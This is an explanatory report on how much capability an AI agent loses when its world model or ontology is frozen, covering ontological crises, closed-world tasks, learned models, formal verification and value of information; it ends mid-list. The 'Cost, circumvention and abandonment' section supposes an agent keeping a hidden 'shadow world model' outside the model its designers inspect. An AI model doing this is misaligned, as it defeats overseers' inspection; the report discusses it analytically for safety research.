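# Capability costs of forbidding an agent to revise its world model

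## What freezing a world model means

A world model is what an agent uses to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. It can be a table of probabilities, a physics simulator or a trained neural network. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and even systems that mainly choose actions. This report uses it for any model that makes such predictions, whether learned or written by hand.

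Every world model has an ontology, meaning the kinds of things, properties and relations it can represent. A traffic model built from cars, lanes and signals can represent a queue at a red light but not a horse on the road. A designer who wants an agent to achieve something in the outside world often writes the goal in the ontology's terms, which works as long as the designer understands those terms and the agent keeps using them. If the agent later rebuilds its model from different concepts, the goal may no longer refer to anything in it.

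Some proposals for safe AI forbid an agent to rebuild its world model by giving it a frozen ontology, which it may not change after a set date. The capability cost of this rule is how much worse the agent performs than the same agent would without it.

### A corridor with one cell too many

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a small example. An agent stands in a corridor that has five cells in a row, but its world model has only four. The agent can move left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it in place. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

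De Blanc discusses how the agent should change its model but does not work through the case where it is forbidden to. His transition tables are enough to do so, and what follows is inferred from them.

The frozen agent starts at the left end and moves right. After each of the first two moves, its model correctly predicts the observation "neither end". After the third, the model predicts "right end" with probability 1, but the agent is in the fourth of five cells and sees "neither end", which the model gave probability zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, divides by the probability of the observation, so the agent would have to divide zero by zero. It therefore can't compute where it is, and what it does next depends on how its programmer handled the error.

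Whether the agent fails at the task depends on its plan. If it plans three moves and carries them out without looking, it ends one cell short of the goal. If it follows the rule "go right until the right-end signal appears", it arrives after four moves and loses nothing, although its model is still wrong. Under the four-cell model, both plans should reach the goal in three moves, so the agent has no reason of its own to prefer the one that works. It would choose that plan only by luck or if a designer had built in the preference.

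### Carrying the goal into a new model

De Blanc's alternative is to let the agent adopt the five-cell model. This fixes its predictions but leaves its goal undefined, because the designer assigned values to the cells of a four-cell corridor and the new model contains five different ones. An agent whose goal is not defined in the terms of its new world model is in an ontological crisis. De Blanc's other illustration is an agent that was taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and perhaps not objects at all, it is no longer obvious how it should score anything. An entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that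 many of their aims no longer make sense.

To resolve the crisis, de Blanc constructs a translation map, a rule that matches each state of the new ontology to states of the old one. The match can be probabilistic, so one new state can count as half one old state and half another. The agent then values a new state by translating it into old states and averaging their values.

The hard part is choosing the map. De Blanc wants it to depend only on how the two models behave, not on how their states are labeled. He looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model be used in place of the other. For example, we can translate a cell in the five-cell model into the four-cell model, predict there what a move to the right will do, and translate the result back. The answer should be as close as possible to what the five-cell model predicts directly. The same should hold starting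 from the four-cell model, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match after translation. He computes each mismatch using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and adds up the mismatches. A simple search then starts from random maps and keeps making changes that lower the total.

The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It mapped the new second cell to the old second cell and the new fourth to the old third, and split the middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. Applying this mapping to the goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other cell a utility of 0, so the agent walks to the true end of the corridor. De Blanc mentions one other, slightly less plausible answer, which is to stand one step short of the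 end because the corridor turned out longer than expected. The frozen agent's three-move plan ends in that same cell.

The corridor is an easy example, though. Its right end looks different from every other cell, so almost any sensible map will identify it. If the goal were instead to "stand in the third cell", the same map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The agent would go to the fourth cell, in effect reading "third cell" as "the one next to the right end". "Third from the left" was an equally good reading of the original goal, and the corridor doesn't determine which one the designer meant.

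LessWrong's *ontology identification* makes a similar point about an agent built to produce diamonds, which its designers defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Once it learns that atoms have nuclei, it must decide whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. That decision depends partly on what is worth wanting, and a translation map includes an answer even if nobody noticed there was a decision to make.

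De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and unchanged sensors and actions, and the computation becomes infeasible for large ontologies. In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why he used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution one treats as the true one. These objections don't affect the result for the corridor, but they matter for anyone who hopes to avoid freezing an ontology by relying on a map, since the case for freezing gets stronger if no trustworthy map exists.

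A designer can avoid the problem without freezing the model. One way is to define the goal over the agent's inputs alone, as in a system that maximizes a reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes specifying the goal as a description that will match certain objects in whatever model the agent later learns. This requires the designer to make assumptions about an environment model that does not exist yet.

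De Blanc dismisses leaving the ontology alone in half a sentence, "An agent with a fixed ontology is not a very powerful agent", and gives no argument. The LessWrong entry contains much the same claim, that a fixed ontology severely limits an agent's usefulness, also without argument. The whole debate starts from this claim, but de Blanc's own example shows that it needs qualifying, since the frozen agent with the right stopping rule does as well as an agent with the true model.

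### Three degrees of freezing

How much an agent loses also depends on what exactly the designer freezes, and "fixed ontology" can mean at least three things.

The designer may fix the vocabulary and let the agent learn probabilities. In the corridor, such an agent must keep using a four-cell model but may learn how reliably its moves work. Every trip from left to right takes four moves, although three should be enough in its model, and the only way it can explain the extra move is that its moves sometimes fail. If it fits a single failure rate for all cells, the rate that best explains its experience is one in four. This gives the correct average of four moves per trip. But the agent now gives a three-move trip a probability of about 42 percent and a four-move trip about 32 percent, although it has never made a trip in three moves and never will. (These figures are calculated from de Blanc's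 corridor and do not appear in his paper.) The agent still reaches the right end, but it will be a poor judge of anything that depends on arriving at a particular time.

A stricter designer fixes the laws too, so that the agent can revise only its beliefs about the current state. The agent that divided zero by zero was of this sort. If its designer had written in a slip rate of 1 percent, the third "neither end" would have had a probability of about 2 percent, and the agent would have concluded, with more than 99 percent confidence, that one of its steps had slipped and that it was in the third cell. That conclusion is false, but it would have led the agent to press right once more, which is the correct move. Engineers have long distinguished learning the laws from only tracking the state. Zhu assigns estimating a hidden state under known dynamics to filtering, and dealing with unknown dynamics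 to system identification and reinforcement learning.

The mildest version freezes only the vocabulary the agent uses to judge outcomes. The agent may predict with five cells, or with concepts no designer thought of, but it must score the results in the original terms. One proposal of this kind would permanently anchor an agent's values to its first ontology. Such an agent would not be surprised in the corridor. But it needs a map to translate its new terms into the old ones, so it still has the problem with the third cell, and it can't care about any difference that the old terms are too coarse to express.

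De Blanc's remark about power is most plausible for an agent whose vocabulary and laws are both fixed, and much less obviously true for one that is allowed to use any method of prediction.

### Frozen weights are a different restriction

A large language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay the same while people use it. The system can still build a new world model in its context (the text it is currently working from) or in files that it keeps, so the success of deployed systems with fixed weights doesn't show that freezing a world model has little effect on capability.

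In *Memento 3*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this openly and tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games with no stated rules or goal. The language model's weights never change, but the agent revises a rulebook in plain English and a program that it writes from the rulebook and uses to plan. The rulebook records the agent's current hypotheses about what objects exist, what actions do and what counts as winning. When a prediction fails, the agent revises the rulebook and then the program. In one illustration, the agent had supposed that an action mirrors a badge, saw a change that did not fit, and replaced the rule with a clockwise rotation. The agent adopts a new program only if the language model judges it faithful to the rulebook and the program exactly reproduces every observation recorded so far.

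The agent could correct a rule while keeping a fixed vocabulary. But a revision can also change the proposed entities and internal variables, and each program has its own set of possible states. The agent can therefore go from four cells to five, which a frozen ontology forbids. The agent cleared every level of all 25 public games, using 44 percent as many actions as the human baseline.

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) count the concepts such an agent adds and withdraws. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, starts each game with an empty "concept book", so freezing the book at that point would leave it with no concepts. During play it fills the book with small testable hypotheses written in Python, and it may not continue playing while any of them contradicts what it has recorded. Over the same 25 games, it entered 742 concepts, withdrew 143, and then organized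 the rest into 170 types of object and 283 rules.

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) designed the agent in *OPINE-World* to maintain provisional objects and incomplete explanations because, they say, supplying the symbols in advance is not enough when the right representation is unknown and keeps changing. The agent raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the benchmark's efficiency measure from 1.5 to 78.4 percent. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the freedom to revise concepts, because the comparison changes the whole system around the language model, not only its vocabulary.

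Fixing the language model's weights is a weak restriction on these agents' ontology. The model writes every "new" concept in English and Python, which it had already learned, so in one sense none of these concepts is new to it. But those languages can define nearly anything. To freeze the ontology, a designer would have to fix the list of entities and variables that the rulebook and the programs may use, and then enforce it.

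Fixed weights do limit how well a model can use what it learns in context. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) reports that when language models are shown a random walk over a hidden grid, with ordinary words standing for the positions, their internal representations of those words come to mirror the grid without any change to the weights. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, replicated this on four open-weights models but found that the models mostly could not use these representations. The models continued the walk well when the answer followed it immediately, but much worse when the walk was part of a user's message and the answer came a little later, even though the grid was about equally well represented in both cases. When the task was to infer a rule such as "two positions down" from examples,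 the best accuracy was around 40 percent, on the smaller grid. State-of-the-art reasoning models, which write out their intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable. The agents of Zhao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues put their concepts into text and code that they can test and run, which may be a good part of why they succeed where a purely internal representation goes unused.

In other designs, fixing the weights does fix the world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes agents with a separate neural network that predicts the game and helps train the part that chooses actions. Partway through training, the experimenters stopped updating the predicting network and let everything else continue. The agent's model of Pong could not improve after that, because it was stored only in that network. The experimenters concluded that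 continual updating can contribute to such an agent's performance but does not fully explain how the agents play so well with models that are poor simulators on their own.

Conversely, an agent could retrain its weights every night and still have a frozen ontology, if the training adjusts only the probabilities attached to a fixed list of concepts. The agent with the slipping feet is a small example.

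### Cost, circumvention and abandonment

Little has been written specifically about the capabilities an agent loses when its ontology is frozen, but there is an older discussion of a related restriction. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers powerful AI built only from algorithms that humans understand, with no extensive self-modification. The appeal is similar because, according to the entry, such a design would probably make several safety problems much simpler, including that of finding the objects of a goal inside a changing world model. The entry covers three disputes, and each has a counterpart for frozen ontologies.

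Arbital acknowledges that the restriction means deliberately giving up whatever capability self-improvement would bring, and says that nobody knows how much that is. For a frozen ontology, the corridor example suggests that the loss will vary widely with the task and the degree of freezing, from nothing to failure at the third step.

An agent might also circumvent the freeze. People cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic better, so they built calculators. According to Arbital, an agent might do something similar if its permitted way of thinking is far from the way it would prefer to think, and its supervisors would probably miss some cases. An agent confined to four cells might come to keep a count of its steps outside the official model, which is the one its designers inspect and attached the goal to. Such knowledge is a shadow world model if it guides what the agent does. It would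 recover some of the lost capability but undermine the inspection that the freeze was meant to make possible.

The last dispute is about whether developers would keep to the restriction. A commenter on the Arbital entry sees it as another case of building inefficient AI and then coordinating to resist the competitive pressure to use something better. He thinks this approach is "clearly doomed" unless the world becomes convinced that the situation is extraordinarily dire. The reply in the same thread is that the restriction matters in a narrower case, where an organization with large resources and perhaps better algorithms can give up the gains without falling behind a smaller rival. Who is right depends heavily on how large those gains are.

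## Tasks for which a fixed set of concepts is enough

Letting an agent add concepts gains nothing if it never needs one that it lacks. A designer can count on this only in a closed-world task, where someone could list in advance everything that affects success. In an open-world task, success can also depend on kinds of things that nobody listed.

The term "closed-world assumption" comes from database theory. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, used it for the rule that a statement counts as false if it doesn't follow from the database. For example, if an airline's database of flights and the cities they connect has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk will conclude that no such connection exists.

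Under the closed-world assumption, a database treats any fact it doesn't list as false. Reiter gives the example of a database of four teachers that lists two of them as teaching a certain student. If someone asks who does not teach that student, the answer under this assumption is the other two teachers. In ordinary logic the answer is nobody, because a missing entry proves nothing. The assumption saves a great deal of storage, since there are usually far more negative facts than positive ones. Reiter points out that it requires total knowledge of the domain, a condition he thought most applications meet.

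The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the statement that a flight leaves from gate 1 or gate 2. The database doesn't imply that the flight leaves from gate 1, or that it leaves from gate 2, so both claims count as false, which contradicts the statement. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database whose rules never have an "or" in their conclusions.

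A frozen ontology must also contain the concepts its task requires. The airline can add a new flight to its table without needing a new concept. But if the database has no way to represent a closed airspace, it will keep listing a connection that volcanic ash has cut. Reiter's closed-world assumption covers every relation in the vocabulary but none outside it. Even within the vocabulary, a database may be complete for only part of its domain, and Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues propose a way to mark which part in *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*. An agent could similarly treat its list of flights as complete and its list of reasons for cancellation as incomplete, provided it had a category for "some other reason".

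### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, who founded modern Bayesian decision theory, made a similar distinction for decisions. In his theory, an agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world, updates them by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected value. Savage thought it "preposterous" to use the theory outside what he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with his two proverbs: in a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one you can cross some bridges only when you come to them.

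Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage was so strict. Savage's theory requires only that an agent's choices be consistent, which does not guarantee that its beliefs are accurate. His remedy was for the agent to consider beforehand everything it might learn, ask what it would then believe, and adjust its opinions until they all fit. After that, the agent needs only Bayes' rule. Binmore argues that this preparation is impossible in science, because nobody can guess which sets of possible states will later seem reasonable. Nobody would say that Newton should have considered whether a photon can be in two places at once. Binmore thinks an agent would be foolish not to think again when something happens that it had not thought through, and it may then change its mind in a way that Bayes' rule does not allow.

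Savage's argument supports freezing an agent's ontology in small worlds. Binmore's gives a reason to expect capability losses elsewhere, because an agent with a frozen ontology can't revise its concepts.

Binmore counts games as small worlds "almost by definition", although nobody can look ahead through all of chess. A world can be too big to compute even when every possibility is specified. New concepts may help with that problem, even though freezing the ontology does not cause it. A beginner who learns what a pin is (when a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one) plays better, although the rules already determined every pin on the board. So an agent in a closed-world task can describe the world without new concepts and still benefit from new shorthand for reasoning about it.

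### A test for closed tasks

These ideas suggest a test, although neither Reiter nor Savage stated it in this form. A task is closed if:

- the variables on the designer's list determine success, or at least its odds;
- the rules connecting those variables don't change while the agent is working;
- no outside party can introduce a kind of event that is not on the list.

Chess passes. The position and a little history, such as whether the king has moved, determine which moves are legal and whether the game is over. The opponent can surprise the agent, but only with a legal move. (A chess tournament does not pass, because it can end in a power cut or an accusation of cheating.)

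A fixed set of concepts is also enough for checking a formal proof. The checker needs only the text, the axioms and the rules of inference. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. Mathematicians keep adding vocabulary, but a checker can expand each new definition into the old terms. Whether the theorem is the one somebody needed is a separate, open-ended question.

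In a warehouse, the condition about outside parties fails first. Most new products only need a new row in a table, with a size, a weight and a shelf. But a supplier may start shipping batteries that must be kept apart from certain other goods, and the model may have no relation for "keep apart". The operator controls the building, though, and can turn such goods away until someone updates the model. Fixing the set of concepts should therefore do little to limit the agent here, as long as someone checks incoming goods.

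A fixed set of concepts stops being enough sooner in medical triage, which sorts patients by urgency. The variables on the form do not determine who survives, because a patient may have an undiagnosed condition or take a medicine that she did not mention. A triage score can still give useful odds as long as the same kinds of patients keep arriving, but a new infection can change what a cough and a fever predict. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious medical agent, which would diagnose diseases and recommend treatments using a model of the human body and environmental factors, but they report no test of it.

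Company strategy meets none of the conditions, and the one about outside parties is probably the most important. Rivals have a reason to look for moves the company has not listed, whereas a virus does not look for gaps in a triage form. In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore puts macroeconomic enterprise among the large worlds, together with scientific discovery. His 2017 paper gives the credit crunch of 2007–2008 as an example of the surprises he means.

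Whether a fixed set of concepts is enough also depends on how the designer defines success. Applying a published triage table correctly is a closed task, while saving as many patients as possible is an open one, even though the same agent might do both. An agent with fixed concepts may lose nothing when it is scored on how well it applies the table, but that score leaves out the harm to patients whom the table sorts wrongly.

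### Programs that received the rules and programs that learned them

Board games offer a fairly direct comparison between a fixed model and a learned one. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. It was given the rules and used them as a perfect simulator when it searched ahead, so both the vocabulary and the laws of its game model were fixed. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) then introduced MuZero, which had to learn its model.

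MuZero turns its observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. For each move it considers, a neural network predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. Another network uses that state to predict which move to play and the outcome of the game. MuZero is trained only to make these predictions of moves, outcomes and rewards accurate. The hidden state does not have to represent pieces or squares, so MuZero could form whatever concepts helped it to plan.

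MuZero, which learns its model of the game, matched AlphaZero, which uses a fixed one, in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. If the fixed model had been holding AlphaZero back, MuZero should have beaten it clearly. MuZero used a smaller network, with 16 blocks of layers against 20, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that it may have been storing useful computation in its search tree. That would be a gain in efficiency, not a sign that the rules of Go lacked a concept. Learning the model only slightly reduced playing strength. With ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times what it had during training, MuZero's search still performed about as well as a search that used the true rules.

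So in these games, using a fixed model reduced performance little or not at all. But that model was true and complete, unlike the four-cell model of the corridor. Only the model of the game was fixed, and AlphaZero judged positions with a neural network that was free to learn any features that helped. A version of AlphaZero that could judge positions only by a list of textbook chess concepts would be a much harsher test of freezing, and the comparison with MuZero doesn't show how well that version would play.

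Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, for which they supplied no rules. They measured scores on a scale where 100 percent is the level of human testers:

| Program | Median score | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | 2041.1% | 4999.2% |
| R2D2 (the previous best) | 1920.6% | 4024.9% |

MuZero did better than R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. R2D2 has no world model, so this comparison gives some evidence of the value of learning one, but it doesn't measure how much capability an agent loses when its model is frozen. In a separate experiment on Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers removed the search and trained the network with R2D2's kind of objective. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Across the Atari games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulated continuations per move, perhaps because the learned models were less accurate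 than in Go.

### Formal models for bounded tasks

One response to these costs is to use fixed formal models only for tasks with clear bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues have the most developed framework for this, although they aim beyond such tasks. Their framework, which they call guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects in the model's terms, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does not. Any such guarantee is relative to the world model.

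Their definition requires the model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the safety specification. This is a closed-world condition, but it can be easier to meet because it concerns safety instead of success. The designer of a delivery robot can't list everything that might delay a parcel, but has a better chance of listing the ways the robot might hit someone.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow learned models, including ones that continue training while the system runs, and do not require a fixed set of concepts. But a proof about one model does not automatically apply to another, so changing the concepts will usually require a new proof. In practice, the concepts would stay roughly fixed between verifications.

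Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write adequate models by hand where the environment is known or controllable, and they cite controllers for airplanes and self-driving cars. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* instead uses aircraft flight control as its example of a large world, because operating conditions are so complex and uncertain. (Its small world is the design of a tin can that uses as little tin as possible.) Both views can be right if the proof covers only certain conditions and another system takes over outside them. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that meets a smaller set of safety requirements. The corridor agent could have used such a monitor, since an observation with probability zero under its model is a clear sign that the assumptions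 have failed. The capability cost would then be whatever the agent leaves undone after the monitor raises an alarm.

They doubt that a fully handwritten model can be accurate enough for an agent that deals with human users, the economy or an ecosystem. They also acknowledge that a model of human behavior may have to give up either readability or accuracy. They suggest specifying a set of actions a person might take and having the verifier check the system against each of them. This keeps the model readable, but the system has to be safe even against very unlikely behavior, which can make it overcautious. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) lists this conservativeness, along with the computing burden, among the obstacles to using formal methods in robots and vehicles.

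Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably works in the model for n steps will work in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that guarantees about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. Someone also has to supply ε, which must include the chance of events for which the model has no terms. What makes a task open also makes ε hard to estimate. They also reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems to me a good argument for writing models down, but it doesn't show that anyone should stop revising them.

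Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

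His example of a chatbot that might spread misinformation is closer to the problem of missing concepts. A user could post an answer on social media, put it in a speech or email it to anyone, so the designer doesn't know which parts of the world to model, and more computing power would not help with that.

Dickson also argues that predicting whether a DNA sequence is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, the state of the art was a simulation of one minimal cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on his essay replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had asked a narrower question, whether a synthesizer can be proved unable to make certain pathogens. Their paper does propose such synthesizers, which is a closed task. But a later example in the paper would reject any sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and that task is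 not closed.

Even the narrow version depends on what the machine does with a sequence that is not on its list. If it treats unlisted sequences as harmless, which is Reiter's closed-world assumption, it lets a new pathogen through. If it refuses every sequence not known to be safe, it stops the new pathogen but also blocks a new medicine, so the gap in the list reduces capability instead of safety.

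### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched to put these ideas into practice. The plan in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) was to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimizing clinical trials.

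The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he dropped the plan to fund specialized AI systems for this work because he expected general frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from that work to mathematical tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in 2027. Poor performance by fixed models is not among the reasons given, so the change is not evidence about how much fixing a model reduces an agent's capability.

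Ammann's plan for the tools avoids building in a single modeling language, which she argues would limit the possible applications too early. The programme is instead looking for a common framework in which people and AI systems can write, combine and refine different languages, and update their models as they learn more. The framework would fix something like a grammar, while each application's vocabulary could still be revised. For scientific models of uncertain systems such as the climate or an economy, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Savage's theory could also offer only consistency, which is why he limited it to small worlds.

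Cybersecurity looks like a promising place to start, because programmers define most of what happens inside a computer. Ammann points to an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. But attackers look for events that the designer did not list. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which a model of the software alone does not represent. They propose extending the proofs to the hardware, which requires someone to first add the missing physical concepts to the model.

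## How a missing concept leads to worse decisions

A missing concept leads to worse decisions when the agent can't distinguish two situations that call for different actions. For example, a repair robot might classify machines only as "working" or "faulty". Suppose 60 percent of faulty machines have fault A, 40 percent have fault B, and each fault needs its own repair. The robot does best by always carrying out repair A, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. A robot that could tell the faults apart would always succeed, so the missing distinction lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points.

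Now suppose a third repair, such as replacing the whole motor, fixes either fault in 95 percent of cases. The robot that knows only "faulty" will switch to it, and the loss falls to 5 points. The robot's ontology still doesn't distinguish the two faults, but that gap now matters much less.

### The loss from a missing distinction

We can write this as a formula. Let s be the true situation, v the coarser description that the frozen ontology allows, a an action and u the value of the result. Then

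Loss = Eₛ[maxₐ E(u | a, s)] − Eᵥ[maxₐ E(u | a, v)]

E is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the average result for an agent that sees the true situation and picks the best action. The second is the average result for an agent that sees only the coarse description. For the robot, the two terms are 1 and 0.6.

The loss is never negative, because the better-informed agent could take the coarse agent's action in every situation that a description v covers and get the same average result. It chooses a different action only where that action is better. The loss is zero when, for each description, one action is best or tied for best in every situation the description covers. Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. Applying it to frozen ontologies is a short inference.

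So the number of concepts an agent lacks is a poor predictor of how badly it will perform. The robot also has no concept of a machine's color, age or manufacturer, but this does no harm if the same repair is best whatever they are.

The formula can overstate the capability cost, because an agent that is free to form the concept "fault A" still has to recognize the fault. If its test identifies the fault correctly 80 percent of the time, it succeeds in 80 percent of cases, and freedom to add the concept raises its success rate by 20 points instead of 40. A test that is right only 60 percent of the time adds nothing, because the robot does just as well by always assuming fault A.

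### Why more data does not help

A frozen agent may still be allowed to learn probabilities, but no amount of experience will make up for the missing concept if every hypothesis the agent can express is false, a condition called misspecification.

As data accumulate, a Bayesian learner's beliefs normally converge on the true value if its model is correct. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that for a learner in this condition, whose model is incorrect, beliefs end up under certain conditions within a fixed set of values, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a much wider class of models that beliefs concentrate near the available hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, the same measure de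 Blanc used to compare his corridor models. Roughly, the learner settles on whichever of its false hypotheses predicts the data best.

Suppose the robot also looks after water pumps. A pump fails with probability 0.1 in a dry week and 0.5 in a humid one, and the two kinds of week are equally common. The robot has no concept of humidity, so it assumes a constant failure rate, q. Over many weeks, 30 percent of its records show a failure. The average log-probability of a record under q is 0.3 log q + 0.7 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.3, so the robot's estimate settles there. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that estimates in exponential models, which include this one, settle in this way under mild assumptions.

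After 100 records, the robot will be 95 percent confident that the rate lies between about 0.21 and 0.39. After 10,000, that range will narrow to 0.29 to 0.31, so the robot will be more certain of a rate that isn't correct for any week.

What this costs depends on the decision the robot has to make. Say that a failure costs 1, and that servicing a pump at the start of a week prevents a failure that week. The robot should service the pump whenever the price of a service is below the failure rate. These are the average weekly costs with and without the concept of humidity, assuming that a robot with the concept can measure humidity before it decides:

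| Price of a service | Cost without the concept | Cost with the concept | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The robot's belief is equally wrong in every row. Servicing is worth doing every week if it is very cheap and never if it is very expensive, so humidity makes no difference to the decision in either case. The loss is greatest when the price of servicing equals the average failure rate.

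A frozen vocabulary may also contain a substitute for the missing concept. Suppose the robot has the concept of a month, and that 90% of weeks are humid in one half of the year and 10% in the other. It can then learn separate failure rates for the two halves, 0.46 and 0.14. At a service price of 0.30, its average cost falls to 0.22, which recovers four fifths of the loss. To estimate the loss from a missing concept, a designer therefore has to check what else in the ontology is correlated with it.

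A frozen agent can also do worse than the formula implies. The formula assumes that the agent has the right probabilities for its coarse descriptions, as the robot does when it learns the average rate of 0.3. Suppose instead that its designer allowed only two hypotheses, a constant rate of 0.1 and a constant rate of 0.5. The second is closer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence (0.08 against 0.15), so after 100 records with 30 failures, a robot that began with even odds would favor it by more than 1,000 to 1. If each service costs 0.40, the robot would then service the pump every week, although never servicing it would cost only 0.30 a week. It would lose 0.15 a week compared with a robot that understands humidity, instead of 0.05.

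An agent that leaves the true hypothesis out of its model may never settle on a belief. Berk's 1966 paper includes an example of this, and a fair coin can also produce it. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 25 percent of the time or 75 percent, and starts with even odds. Each head triples the odds in favor of 75 percent, and each tail divides them by three. A surplus of five heads makes the agent more than 99 percent sure that the coin favors heads, and a later surplus of five tails makes it equally sure of the opposite. Because the coin is fair, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent never stops changing its mind.

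### How errors add up over a long plan

An agent that must get many decisions right in a row can fail more often than its error rate on any one of them suggests. If a production line needs five repaired machines and stops when any one fails, the robot that succeeds 60 percent of the time per machine gets the line running in about 8 percent of cases. With the repair that works 95 percent of the time, the line runs in 77 percent of cases, but this falls to 36 percent if the line has 20 machines.

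Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied the general case as state abstraction, which means grouping the states of a task and telling the agent only which group the current state belongs to. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) describes five kinds of exact abstraction, in which all states in a group must have the same value of some quantity. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next.) A central result is that an agent can plan with such groups without losing anything. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) examines how much an agent can lose when the states in a group are only similar.

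In their setup each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is below 1. The most an agent can earn in total is then 1/(1 − γ), or 20 when γ is 0.95. Two states may share a group if, for every action, the total that the agent could earn by taking that action and then behaving perfectly differs by at most ε. An agent that plans perfectly with the groups will earn less than an agent that plans perfectly with the original states by at most

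2ε/(1 − γ)²

The proof shows where the errors come from:

- Grouping misjudges the value of an action by up to ε at the current step, and the values of later steps, on which it depends, have the same problem. Adding these errors with their discounts gives ε/(1 − γ).
- An agent that compares two actions may overrate one by that amount and underrate the other by the same amount, so it may choose an action that is worse by 2ε/(1 − γ).
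- It can make such a choice at every step, which brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

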